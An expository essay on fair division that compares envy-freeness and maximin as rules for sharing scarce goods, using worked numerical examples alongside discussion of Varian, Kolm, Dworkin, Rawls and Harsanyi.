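# Envy-freeness and maximin as rules for dividing scarce goods

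## What does it mean to divide scarce goods fairly?

Fair division is the study of how to share a limited stock of goods among people who each have a claim on it. For example, heirs split an estate, a university assigns places in oversubscribed courses, and a health service decides who gets a drug in short supply. The Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster began the mathematical theory in the 1940s. Software now does some of the dividing. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) mentions Course Match, which assigns courses at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and the website Spliddit, which helped roommates share the rent.

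This work uses two ideas of fairness. An allocation is envy-free when nobody prefers another person's share to their own. A maximin allocation is one in which whoever ends up worst off does as well as possible.

Writers use "maximin" for two things. One is the rule that raises the lowest utility, usually called max-min fairness or egalitarian welfare, as in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026). The other is the maximin share, which guarantees each person separately the value she could secure by sorting the goods into as many bundles as there are people and then receiving the worst bundle. A division can give everyone their maximin share and still not be max-min fair.

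### The basic terms

An agent is a person or group with a claim on the goods, and an allocation is who receives what. An agent's utility, or value, for a share is a number measuring how good that share is for the agent. Most of the literature assumes that values are additive, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. This assumption fails for gloves, since a left glove alone is worth much less than half a pair. *The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, allows a broader class of utilities. In one of its examples, an agent's utility is the square root of the total amount received, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

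They also assume a central decision maker who knows everyone's preferences and fully controls the outcome. In practice, claimants may exaggerate, and a planner who relies on their reports can choose a division that is fair by the reported values but not by the true ones. The definitions below take the true values as given.

### Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing one unit of good A and one unit of good B. Both goods can be split into any fractions. Ann values all of A at 8 and all of B at 2, while Ben values A at 6 and B at 4. Values are additive, so each of them values both goods together at 10. A fraction of a good is worth that fraction of its value, so half of A is worth 4 to Ann and 3 to Ben.

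An obvious division gives Ann and Ben half of each good. Their shares are identical and worth 5 to each of them, so neither envies the other. But the division is wasteful, because both would gain if Ann gave Ben her half of B in return for a quarter of A. She would then have 6 and he would have 5.5. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no other feasible allocation helps someone without hurting someone else, so the half-and-half division is not Pareto efficient.

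Under the utilitarian rule, a planner chooses the allocation with the largest sum of utilities. Here each good goes to whoever values it more, so Ann gets A and Ben gets B. Ann's utility is 8 and Ben's is 4, for a total of 12. This allocation is also Pareto efficient, but Ben envies Ann because he values her share at 6 and his own at 4.

Ben also values his share at less than half of the stock, so the division fails an older standard, proportionality, which requires that each of *n* agents get at least 1/*n* of the whole by their own valuation. With two agents and additive values, proportionality is equivalent to envy-freeness, because an agent who holds at least half of the whole cannot prefer the rest. With three agents, a division can be proportional without being envy-free. In an example from Amanatidis and colleagues, the first agent values four goods at 10, 6, 6 and 8, a total of 30,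 so her proportional share is 10. She receives the first good, which is worth exactly that to her. Everyone else also gets a proportional share, but she envies the agent who receives the second and third goods, because she values them at 12 together.

Suppose a fraction *t* of A moves from Ann to Ben. Ann then has a utility of 8(1 − *t*) and Ben has 4 + 6*t*. Ben values Ann's remaining share at 6(1 − *t*), so he stops envying her once 4 + 6*t* is at least 6(1 − *t*), which happens at *t* = 1/6. Their utilities are then 6.67 and 5. Every transfer of A lowers the total, since a whole unit is worth 8 to Ann and only 6 to Ben, so the smallest transfer that removes the envy lowers it least. The total falls from 12 to 11.67, a loss of just under 3 percent. Bertsimas and colleagues call this fractional loss the price of fairness.

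The same division also maximizes Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities. The idea goes back to John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. For Ann and Ben the product is 8(1 − *t*)(4 + 6*t*), which peaks at *t* = 1/6 with a value of 33.3, against 32 for the utilitarian split. Its lack of envy is no accident. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, by Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, starts from the known fact that maximizing the product gives strong fairness guarantees when goods are divisible. That this division also has the highest total utility of any envy-free division owes more to the small size of the example. With three or more goods, the division with the largest product can have a lower total utility than another envy-free division.

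Engineers call the Nash rule proportional fairness, an unfortunate name because the rule is not the same as proportionality. The name refers to percentage changes. An allocation is proportionally fair if the agents' percentage gains and losses from moving to any other feasible allocation add up to zero or less. For example, in a move from 6.67 and 5 to the utilitarian split, Ann gains 20 percent and Ben loses 20 percent, so the changes add up to zero.

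Max-min fairness requires a larger transfer. Ben still has the lower utility at *t* = 1/6, so a planner who cares first about the lowest utility keeps moving A to him until their utilities are equal. This happens when 8(1 − *t*) = 4 + 6*t*, which gives *t* = 2/7, a utility of 5.71 for each, and a total of 11.43. Any further transfer would leave Ann worse off than Ben.

This division is also equitable, meaning that all agents get the same utility. So are the half-and-half division, which gives each agent 5, and throwing both goods away, which gives each agent zero. Equitability alone doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum utility, which is one reason to treat it as a different standard from max-min fairness even when a division satisfies both.

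For two people, a simple procedure called Adjusted Winner produces the same division. Each good first goes to whoever values it more. The person with the higher utility then transfers goods to the other until their utilities are equal, starting with the good for which the ratio of her valuation to the other person's is smallest. According to *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015), the outcome is envy-free, equitable and Pareto efficient, and at most one good has to be split. Ann starts ahead by 8 to 4 and has only A to give, so she transfers 2/7 of it.

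| Division | Ann | Ben | Total | Product | Ann's share as Ben values it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each good to whoever values it more (utilitarian) | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 6 |
| 1/6 of A moves to Ben (largest Nash product) | 6.67 | 5 | 11.67 | 33.3 | 5 |
| 2/7 of A moves to Ben (max-min) | 5.71 | 5.71 | 11.43 | 32.7 | 4.29 |
| Half of each good to each person | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The utilitarian, Nash and max-min rules belong to one family, in which a planner maximises the sum of *u*^(1 − α)/(1 − α) over the agents' utilities *u*, for some number α of zero or more. Setting α = 0 gives the utilitarian rule. The rule approaches the Nash rule as α approaches 1, and max-min fairness as α grows without limit. For Ann and Ben, α = 2 moves about 0.23 of A, between the Nash rule's 1/6 and the max-min rule's 2/7. A planner can therefore give more weight to the worst-off by raising α, but the mathematics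 doesn't determine which value to choose.

Maximin in its bare form considers only the lowest utility. The economist Marc Fleurbaey's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, compares three distributions among three people: (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). Bare maximin ranks them equally because the lowest utility is 1 in each. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest utility, then the next, so it ranks (1, 3, 6) highest and (1, 2, 5) lowest. Bertsimas and colleagues, like many authors, include this step in what they call max-min fairness. It matters when the worst-off person is already as well off as possible and there is still something left to distribute.

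### Comparing within a person and between people

Envy-freeness and max-min fairness rest on different kinds of comparison. Whether Ben envies Ann depends only on how Ben values his bundle and hers. Max-min fairness requires comparing Ann's 5.71 with Ben's 5.71 and holding that the two are equally well off. *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (Hosseini, Xia and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes envy-freeness, which compares within a person, from equitability, which compares between persons.

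The utilitarian and max-min allocations depend on the scale of each person's numbers. Suppose we triple Ann's numbers, so that she values A at 24 and B at 6. Her tastes are the same, since A is still worth four times as much to her as B. Every envy test gives the same result, because both sides of each of Ann's comparisons triple. The Nash product is still largest when 1/6 of A moves to Ben, because tripling Ann's utility triples every product. But the utilitarian planner now gives both goods to Ann, for utilities of 30 and 0, while the max-min planner moves two thirds of A to Ben, which leaves each of them with 8. Ann values Ben's share at 22, so she envies him heavily.

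So a planner who wants to raise the lowest utility, or the total, needs some reason to think that one unit of utility for Ann equals one unit for Ben. A common answer is to normalise. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes an egalitarian rule that scales each person's values so that the whole pile is worth 1 to everyone, then applies leximin. Bertsimas and colleagues scale utilities so that the highest utility each agent could get is the same. Ann and Ben each originally valued the whole stock at 10, so their values were already normalised, and normalising the tripled version gives the 2/7 split again.

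Normalising keeps rescaling from affecting the arithmetic, but it still compares people, because it treats having everything as counting equally for each of them. That may be reasonable for two heirs with similar lives. It is harder to accept when one claimant is desperate for the goods and the other would hardly miss them, because normalising removes that difference.

Envy-freeness avoids the problem but requires other information. Suppose a different Ben values A at 3 and B at 4. Giving A to Ann and B to him again produces utilities of 8 and 4, but this Ben does not envy Ann, since he values her share at only 3. Anyone who sees only the pair (8, 4) cannot tell the two Bens apart. Envy depends on how each person ranks the bundles, so testing for it does not require numerical utilities. A max-min planner who compares the raw numbers wants to move some of A to Ben in both cases.

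This is why many economists see envy-freeness as a form of equality suited to people who differ. Equal shares are easy to define when everyone wants the same thing. Arnsperger's (1994) survey, *Envy-Freeness and Distributive Justice*, presents envy-freeness as a way to express an ideal of equality in societies where preferences and endowments vary. The word "envy" is a little misleading because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (an earlier version of Fleurbaey's entry) points out, it involves no feeling. A person "envies" another if she would prefer the other's bundle, even if she doesn't know the other person exists.

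The two rules also differ when the goods are indivisible. Suppose A is a house and B is a car. None of the four possible allocations is envy-free, because whoever doesn't get the house envies the person who does. Max-min fairness still selects an allocation, the house to Ann and the car to Ben, because its lowest utility is 4, compared with 2 if they swap and 0 if one person gets both. Max-min fairness ranks allocations, so at least one always comes out highest when there are finitely many, whereas every available allocation may fail the test of envy-freeness. Some researchers therefore use weaker versions of the test for indivisible goods, such as envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which allows envy if removing some one good from the envied bundle would eliminate it, and envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), which allows envy only if removing any one good would.

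### When the rule comes from data

Ann and Ben can say what the goods are worth to them, but a hospital with too few places in a treatment programme, or a city with too few slots in a job-training scheme, mostly has records of who applied in the past, who got a place, and how things turned out. An analyst can use these records to fit a learned allocation rule, usually called a policy, which takes recorded characteristics such as age or test results and gives a probability of receiving the treatment.

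*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses a standard setup in which each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. The benefit of the treatment is the first minus the second. If a patient would recover with probability 0.7 when treated and 0.4 when not, the benefit is 0.3, and a policy that gives her an even chance of treatment gives her a recovery probability of 0.55. In general, a person's expected outcome is π*Y*(1) + (1 − π)*Y*(0), where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the outcomes with and without treatment and π is the probability of treatment. The policy's value is the average of this expected outcome over the whole population, and the group value is the average over one group, such as women or people over 65.

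Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a treatment, so an analyst has to estimate the missing outcome from other people with similar characteristics. That works only if past decision makers treated some of these people and not others, and did not base their choices on factors that affect the outcome but are missing from the records.

A group value also differs from Ann's utility in two ways. First, it is an average, so a group in which half the members recover with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.2 has the same value as a group in which everyone recovers with probability 0.55. Second, the outcome is whatever the records measure, which need not be the recipient's own good. In the lending example that Frauen and colleagues use to explain their notation, the decision is whether to approve a loan and the outcome is the lender's profit.

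## What does a division without envy guarantee, and what does it overlook?

Several people arrived at the envy test independently. According to Kolm's *Justice and Equity* (1997), the physicist Paul Ehrenfest suggested it in 1925 to his student Jan Tinbergen, who applied it to wages and occupations in a 1946 Dutch book. George Gamow and Marvin Stern raised the question of envy over slices of cake in a 1958 puzzle book. Economists mostly know the test from Duncan Foley, who stated it in a 1967 article on public spending, in what Kolm calls a "casual remark". Kolm himself analysed the criterion at length in his book, which first appeared in French in 1971.

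Equal shares are always envy-free, but they can be wasteful, like the half-and-half split between Ann and Ben. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called an allocation fair when it is both envy-free and Pareto efficient, and most later work is about when an allocation can be both.

### Equal incomes at market prices

When the goods already exist and people can split them, a market with equal incomes achieves both. Suppose a planner gives each of *n* people 1 token, which has no use outside the sale, and sets a price for each good. Everyone buys their favorite bundle among those they can afford. The planner adjusts the prices until they clear the market, meaning that people together want exactly the available stock.

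Nobody then envies anybody else. Everyone had 1 token to spend and each person's bundle cost at most 1 token, so everyone could have bought any other person's bundle but chose their own.

The outcome is also efficient. Suppose some other division of the same goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than 1 token at the market prices, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least 1 token. If one cost less, that person could have bought it, spent the change on a little more of something, and done better than with the bundle they chose. The new bundles therefore cost more than *n* tokens in total. But they contain the same goods as the old bundles, which cost exactly *n*, so no such division exists.

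For Ann and Ben, the prices that clear the market are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Ann gets 8/1.2 = 6.67 units of value per token from A and only 2.5 from B, so she spends her whole token on A and receives 5/6 of it. Ben gets 5 per token from either good, so he is willing to spend 0.8 on all of B and 0.2 on the remaining 1/6 of A. This is the Nash split from the previous section.

When everyone has the same income, each person can afford an equal share of every good, so nobody ends up worse off than under equal division. People with the same tastes end up equally well off, judged by those tastes.

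The argument assumes that market-clearing prices exist. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007) gives the standard conditions, which are that people want more rather than less and that their preferences are convex, meaning roughly that they like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. Someone who would enjoy a week of skiing or a week at the beach, but not half of each, has non-convex preferences. Without convexity, an envy-free and efficient allocation may not exist. In some cases with two goods and three people, every efficient allocation gives someone at least as much of everything as another person, and more of something.

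A split can pass the test without coming from a market. Ann envies Ben only if he gets more than 3/8 of A as well as all of B, so every split that gives him all of B and between 1/6 and 3/8 of A is efficient and envy-free. Ann's utility ranges from 6.67 down to 5 across these splits, and the test gives no basis for choosing among them. It becomes much more selective in large populations. Thomson describes a 1976 theorem of Varian's that, under some smoothness conditions, only a market with equal incomes is efficient and envy-free when there is a continuum of people with continuously varying tastes. In a large and varied society, therefore, the test amounts to requiring equal purchasing power.

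### Trade and unequal starting points

Voluntary trade can create envy where there was none. Suppose Cara, whose tastes are the same as Ann's, joins Ann and Ben, and each of the three receives a third of each good. Ann then gives Ben her third of B in return for a sixth of A. Ann's utility rises from 3.33 to 4 and Ben's from 3.33 to 3.67. Cara still has her original share, which she values at 3.33, but she values Ann's new share at 4, so she envies Ann.

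One reaction is that Cara has no complaint, because nobody took anything from her. Another is that she had the same goods as Ann and the same reason to trade with Ben, but didn't get the chance. The equal-income market avoids this problem by offering everyone the same terms. Ordinary bargaining doesn't avoid it, and Thomson notes that with three or more people, envy can remain after trade from equal shares, even when no group could do better using only its own members' original shares.

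The test also ignores what people owned beforehand. In *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025) give an example of two traders with identical tastes. One starts with 2 units of the first good and 1 of the second, and the other starts with 1 of each. After they trade at market prices, the poorer trader envies the richer one. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues argue that this envy is unjustified because the richer trader brought more to the market, and they propose counting envy only between people who began with the same resources.

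This makes the criterion much weaker. Every market outcome passes, however unequal the starting point, and if no two people start with the same goods, every allocation passes. A stricter version in the same paper lets a person object to anyone whose starting goods are worth no more than hers at given prices. But it still takes the starting distribution as given, which may be what the poorer trader objects to.

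### When people have to produce the goods

In 1974 the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed that when people must work to produce the goods and differ in talent, there may be no efficient allocation without envy. This can happen even when preferences and technology are simple.

Dana can make 10 units of food in a day and Eli can make 1. Dana would give up 9 units of food for a day's rest, while Eli would give up only 2. A person's bundle now consists of food and rest, so one person envies another if they prefer the other's combination of food and working hours to their own.

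In any efficient allocation, Dana works all day, because she makes 10 units of food and needs only 9 to make up for the lost rest. Eli would make 1 unit and would need 2 to make up for the lost rest, so he rests, unless he receives no food and works for Dana's benefit, in which case he envies her. When Dana works and Eli rests, she needs at least 9 more units of food than he has to avoid envying him, but he envies her if she has more than 2 units more than he does, so no division of the food prevents envy.

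If Dana has 5 units more than Eli, they envy each other. Mutual envy can't occur at an efficient allocation of goods that already exist, since both people would gain by swapping. Dana and Eli can't swap, because Eli can't do Dana's work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to a conflict between two principles that the envy test combines. The compensation principle requires that people with the same tastes end up equally well off, whatever their talents. The reward principle requires that people with the same talents not envy each other, so nobody gets special treatment for their tastes. Suppose we add a skilled worker who shares Eli's mild dislike of work and an unskilled one who shares Dana's strong dislike, and that the skilled pair work while the unskilled pair rest. Reward then requires equal food within each pair. Compensation requires a food gap of 9 between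 the two who strongly dislike work and a gap of 2 between the two who mildly dislike it. But if food is equal within each pair, the two gaps must be the same size.

The difficulty disappears when everyone has the same talents or the same tastes. It also disappears when the inputs are things nobody consumes directly, such as machines. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, proves that efficient envy-free allocations exist in that case, but argues that envy-freeness is the wrong idea of fairness there.

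Economists have proposed several changes to the rule for the general case. Varian adjusted the comparison for productivity, so that Eli's envy of Dana counts only if he would still want her food after working long enough to produce what she produced, which would take him ten days. A market in which people own their own time satisfies this version, but it lets talented people keep everything their talent brings. Another proposal gives everyone an equal share of all goods, including everyone's working time. Dana's day is then worth 10 units of food and Eli's is worth 1, so each has a budget of 5.5. Dana has to buy back her own time at 10 units a day, which is more than her rest is worth to her, so she works all day and gets 5.5 units of food. Eli pays 1 unit for his day of rest and has 4.5 left.

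Pazner and Schmeidler's own proposal, from 1978, is egalitarian equivalence. An allocation is egalitarian-equivalent if everyone finds their share exactly as good as the same reference bundle. This bundle is only a standard of comparison, so the planner needn't be able to give it to everyone. Efficient allocations of this kind exist under very general conditions, including in Dana and Eli's case. For example, if Dana works and gets 6 units of food while Eli rests and gets 4, both are as well off as they would be with 6 units of food and no rest.

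| Rule | Dana's food (she works) | Eli's food (he rests) | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person owns their own time | 10 | 0 | Eli |
| Equal shares of everyone's time | 5.5 | 4.5 | Dana |
| Egalitarian equivalence; reference is 6 food and no rest | 6 | 4 | Dana |
| Egalitarian equivalence; reference is 0.5 food and a day's rest | 9.5 | 0.5 | Eli |

The last two rows show how much depends on the reference bundle, but the criterion does not determine which one to use. Kranich (1995), in *Equity and Economic Theory*, raises the more serious objection that one person may get everything and another nothing. Suppose there is one left glove and one right glove. Fay wants a pair to wear and has no use for a single glove, while Gus unravels gloves for their wool and values each at 1. Giving Gus both gloves is efficient. It is also egalitarian-equivalent, with two left gloves as the reference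 bundle, because they are worth 2 to Gus, the same as what he has, and nothing to Fay, who has nothing.

Requiring the reference bundle to contain the goods in the same proportions as the total stock rules out this case. When the goods already exist, this requirement also guarantees everyone at least the value of an equal share. However, Thomson notes that with three or more people, one person may still get more of every good than another. In some economies this happens at every efficient allocation that is egalitarian-equivalent.

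Egalitarian equivalence has an advantage over envy-freeness. A planner can apply it so that everyone gains when resources or technology improve. In an equal-income market, by contrast, a better technology can change prices and leave some people worse off.

### Equal liberty or equal welfare?

Arnsperger's 1994 survey moves from simple distribution to unequal native talents and then to production. It also covers attempts to minimise envy and to avoid "domination", and lists five major difficulties as directions for research. Envy can be measured by counting the envious pairs, or by finding how far each envied bundle would have to shrink before the envy stopped. Thomson describes a condition for avoiding domination, proposed by the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, which requires that no two people have bundles such that everyone prefers one to the other. Dana and Eli meet this condition if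 Dana has 5 units more food than Eli, because each then prefers the other's position and they disagree about which is better.

Kolm (1996), in *Playing Fair with Fairness*, replied that the criticisms gathered in the survey either rest on misunderstandings or have been answered by extending or specifying the principle of envy-freeness. In his view, the principle matters mainly because it is the basic case of equal liberty, and it has little to do with the feeling of envy.

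His argument, which Kolm also sets out in the 1997 foreword to his book, is that if several people choose from the same menu, nobody will prefer another person's choice, since they could have chosen it themselves. Conversely, if nobody prefers another's bundle, the bundles could have come from free choice on a common menu, namely the list of those bundles. If Ann and Ben could each choose either 5/6 of A or all of B with 1/6 of A, each would pick what the market gave them. On this reading, people don't have to be equally satisfied with their choices, just as a fair election doesn't have to please all voters equally.

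In his reply, Arnsperger agreed that "equity" is a better name than "envy-freeness" but had moral doubts about the liberty interpretation. He defended a "welfarist-egalitarian" interpretation, in which the criterion concerns equality in how people fare, and was reluctant to treat individual preferences as morally irrelevant.

When people choose from a common menu, no one envies another's share, but the absence of envy shows only that a common menu could have existed. Suppose an official hands Ann 5/6 of A and Ben the rest, without asking either of them. Given their preferences, each likes their own share at least as much as the other's, so there is no envy, but neither was free to choose. The procedure can also favor one person. If Ann, knowing Ben's values, sorts the goods into two lots and Ben picks one, she can secure 6.67 for herself. If Ben does the sorting, she gets only 5. Neither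 outcome involves envy, but each of them would rather do the sorting.

A different problem for the welfarist interpretation is that levels of welfare don't determine whether there is envy. The two versions of Ben in the previous section had the same utility, but only one envied Ann. Two allocations can even be equally good for everyone while only one is envy-free. Suppose Ann and Ben swap two items, and each is indifferent between them. A third person who likes one item much more than the other may now envy whoever received it. If welfare were all that mattered, the swap could make no moral difference.

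Kolm's interpretation therefore fits the mathematics better, but the liberty it describes is hypothetical unless people chose from the same menu. This is a reason to care about the procedure as well as the result. Unlike a planner who assigns envy-free bundles, an equal-income market lets people choose from a common menu.

### Dworkin's island

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the envy test its best-known role in political philosophy in a 1981 article on equality of resources. He imagined shipwreck survivors auctioning everything on an uninhabited island, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. The auction continues until the market clears and nobody wants to run it again. Under his test, a division of resources is equal only if it is envy-free. According to an *Editors' Note* introducing a later assessment, Dworkin's theory relies heavily on the idea of envy-free allocation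 developed by Foley and Varian.

The auction passes the envy test for the same reason as the equal-income market, but this depends on conditions such as equal budgets and market-clearing prices. In *Dworkin's auction*, Heath (2004) argues that Dworkin misunderstood how the auction works and that it has no conceptual connection with envy-freeness.

Several price lists may pass the envy test, yet people may be much more satisfied under one than another. Course notes on Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) call this a significant gap, because the theory can't say that one list is better than another. Dworkin could answer that resources can be divided equally in more than one way, but that may not satisfy someone who does much worse under one list than another.

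#### Expensive tastes

People with costly tastes get less satisfaction from an equal budget than people who are easily pleased. Suppose Ben cares only about B, which he values at 10. Ann spends her token on A, each good costs 1 token, and Ben gets all of B. If he instead cares only about A and values it at 10, he competes with Ann, the price of A rises to 1.6 tokens, and he gets 5/8 of it, worth 6.25 to him. He envies nobody in either case, so a test for envy doesn't detect that he is less satisfied in the second.

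Dworkin thinks this is right, because the higher price reflects what other people give up when Ben takes more of what they want, and he can't ask them to pay for his tastes. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) describes Dworkin's aim as a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People bear the consequences of their choices, including the choice to consume expensively, but not the consequences of bad luck in what they were born with. This argument is persuasive for tastes that people cultivated or would not want to lose, but weaker for a craving that someone never chose and wishes he didn't have, which looks more like bad luck.

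#### Disability and talent

An equal auction does not compensate someone born blind, who would prefer a sighted person's resources because sight usually makes it easier to earn a living. She can't insure herself either. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) points out that a policy against blindness would cost someone who is already blind more than her care does.

Dworkin therefore asks how much insurance people would buy if they had equal resources and faced the same risk of disability. The state collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefits to people who have the disability. It is doubtful that this restores equality by the envy test. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* notes that someone who can't work may receive a generous payment and still envy people who can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the scheme applies the test behind a veil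 of ignorance, before anyone knows who will be disabled, and that it violates the compensation principle.

The insurance can even take money away from disabled people. Suppose blindness halves the enjoyment a person gets from money, so that an amount *m* brings her 2√*m* if she can see and √*m* if she can't. She has an even chance of being blind and 2 units of money to divide between the two possibilities. To maximise her expected enjoyment, she sets aside 1.6 units for the case where she can see and only 0.4 for the case where she can't. A defender can reply that most disabilities make money more useful, because they create costs for care and equipment, so a sensible buyer would insure heavily against them. That is often true, but the help disabled people receive still depends on how a disability affects the usefulness of money.

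Talent raises a similar problem. Dworkin left people's labour out of the auction because he thought including it would make talented people slaves to their talents. With equal shares of everyone's time, for example, Dana works all day for 5.5 units of food and envies Eli, who rests and gets 4.5. She wouldn't envy him if a day's rest were worth 1 unit of food or less to her. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes Dworkin's claims about envy and slavery, and argues that leaving labour out creates an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians can't justify.

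#### Need

Suppose there are two doses of a medicine. Ann has a serious infection and will probably die unless she gets both doses, while each dose would shorten Ben's mild illness by a day. If each gets one dose, their shares are identical and neither envies the other. Ann's greater need doesn't affect the test, which compares only the shares.

One reply is to include health in the bundle, so that Ann compares her medicine and illness with Ben's. She then envies him, but a planner can't transfer illness, just as he can't give Eli Dana's skill, so there may be no envy-free division.

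Dworkin responds by proposing insurance against illness, which could entitle Ann to both doses. According to Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022), critics may object that a policy based on the average person's choices might not cover a disabled person's needs, and that people who never bought insurance made no choice that could justify the result.

In his book, Kolm uses envy-freeness only for equal liberty and addresses need with a separate principle, "practical justice", which gives priority to the most miserable and applies above all where people's basic needs are unmet. Practical justice is a form of leximin, so it requires comparisons between people, which the envy test does not.

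## Why put the worst-off first, and what does that require?

In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), the philosopher John Rawls (1999) made the best-known case for putting the worst-off first. His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only when they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. It can therefore allow a society in which many people would gladly change places with someone else, which the envy test rules out.

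Suppose a society has nine workers for every manager and can choose among three pay systems. Bonuses for managers attract capable people and raise output, and up to a point they benefit workers too.

| Pay system | Each worker | Each manager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Modest bonuses | 14 | 20 | 14.6 |
| Large bonuses | 12 | 40 | 14.8 |

Equal pay leaves nobody envious, but everyone has less than under either of the other systems. The difference principle selects modest bonuses because they give the workers 14, more than any other system does. The utilitarian rule narrowly selects large bonuses. Under modest bonuses the workers would rather be managers, but returning to equal pay would leave each of them with 4 less.

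Rawls thinks nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they were born into, so talented people have no prior claim to benefit from these advantages in ways that do nothing for others. He starts from an equal division and gives those who gain least a veto over any departure from it. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) discusses Rawls's later defence, which appeals to reciprocity and again measures everyone's gains relative to an equal division. If the comparison started from an existing unequal society, some of the gains would reflect bargaining power that came from past injustice. The gains and losses from the same policy can differ greatly depending on the starting point. For example, modest bonuses benefit everyone compared with equal pay, but compared with large bonuses they cost each manager 20 and gain each worker 2.

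### What Rawls applied it to

Rawls compares people by an index of primary goods, so the numbers in the table are not utilities. Primary goods are things a rational person wants whatever else she wants. Rawls lists rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and later adds a sense of one's own worth. A planner who uses this index only has to identify the worst-off group and decide which combination of goods would be best for its members. She doesn't have to find out how much satisfaction people get from their income or how far the worst-off are below everyone else.

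Rawls applies the principle to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and judges that structure by the prospects of typical members of each group. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over the principle, so a higher income for the workers could not justify taking away their vote.

He also says that the principle does not cover what he calls allocative justice, the division of a given stock among particular people with known wants. Under just institutions, he thinks, people are entitled to whatever they acquire by following the rules, and there is no further fact about which division would be best. His theory therefore does not cover Ann and Ben's problem. Edgren (1995), in *On the relevance of John Rawls's theory of justice to welfare economics*, complains that economists nevertheless use the difference principle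 to judge single allocations. Max-min fairness as economists use it may still be a good rule, but it needs a separate justification.

### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their talents, tastes and place in society. He argues that whatever they agree on is fair, because nobody can tailor the principles to her own case.

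One argument about their choice uses a rule from decision theory, also called maximin, under which a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rawls gives an example with three options and three possible circumstances, with payoffs in hundreds of dollars. The first option pays −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third −5, 6 or 8. The third is the maximin choice, since its largest possible loss is only $500. But if the three circumstances are equally likely, the third option pays $300 on average and each of the others pays $433.

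Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a bad guide. He thinks it is reasonable when the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum she can secure, and might otherwise face an outcome she could hardly accept. He argues that the original position has all three features to a high degree. The parties know almost nothing about the likely state of their society, his principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, and the utilitarian rule might justify serious losses of liberty under some conditions.

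The last two points support the basic liberties better than they support the difference principle. If the alternative is a society that guarantees the same liberties and opportunities and then maximises average utility, citizens don't risk slavery. Someone who cares little about gains above a satisfactory minimum has a reason to want that minimum, but little reason to want it as high as possible. In his preface to the revised edition, Rawls says he would now make this comparison separately, and that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for the liberties.

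In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty and the maximin standard of fairness "two very different things", and sets out to defend the fairness standard without relying on the decision rule.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a utilitarian conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagines someone with a bad job offer in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, who would have to fly to take the Chicago job. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash. A person who follows maximin must therefore stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the other job.

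Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of becoming each member of society and maximises expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average utility. If the numbers in the table were utilities, she would choose large bonuses. Rawls objects to using probabilities that rest on no evidence. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using them. A person who chooses between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if he loses reveals which result she thinks is at least as likely as the other. In the same way, someone who follows maximin acts as if she were nearly certain to end up worst off.

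Rejecting maximin does not establish the equal-probability rule, or vice versa, because there are other rules for choosing without probabilities. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four, including these two. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, which in Rawls's example selects the first option, the one maximin rejects.

A chooser who assigns equal probabilities won't necessarily prefer large bonuses either. If the numbers measure goods and her utility is the square root of what she gets, her expected utility is 3.81 with modest bonuses and 3.75 with large ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very risk-averse observer can come arbitrarily close to maximin. Harsanyi would accept this, since his utilities are meant to reflect how much each outcome matters to people.

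#### Two patients and one dose

Harsanyi mainly argues that the difference principle has unacceptable results. In his best-known case, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the cancer patient should get the drug because he is less fortunate, but that under common sense and utilitarianism the otherwise healthy patient should get it.

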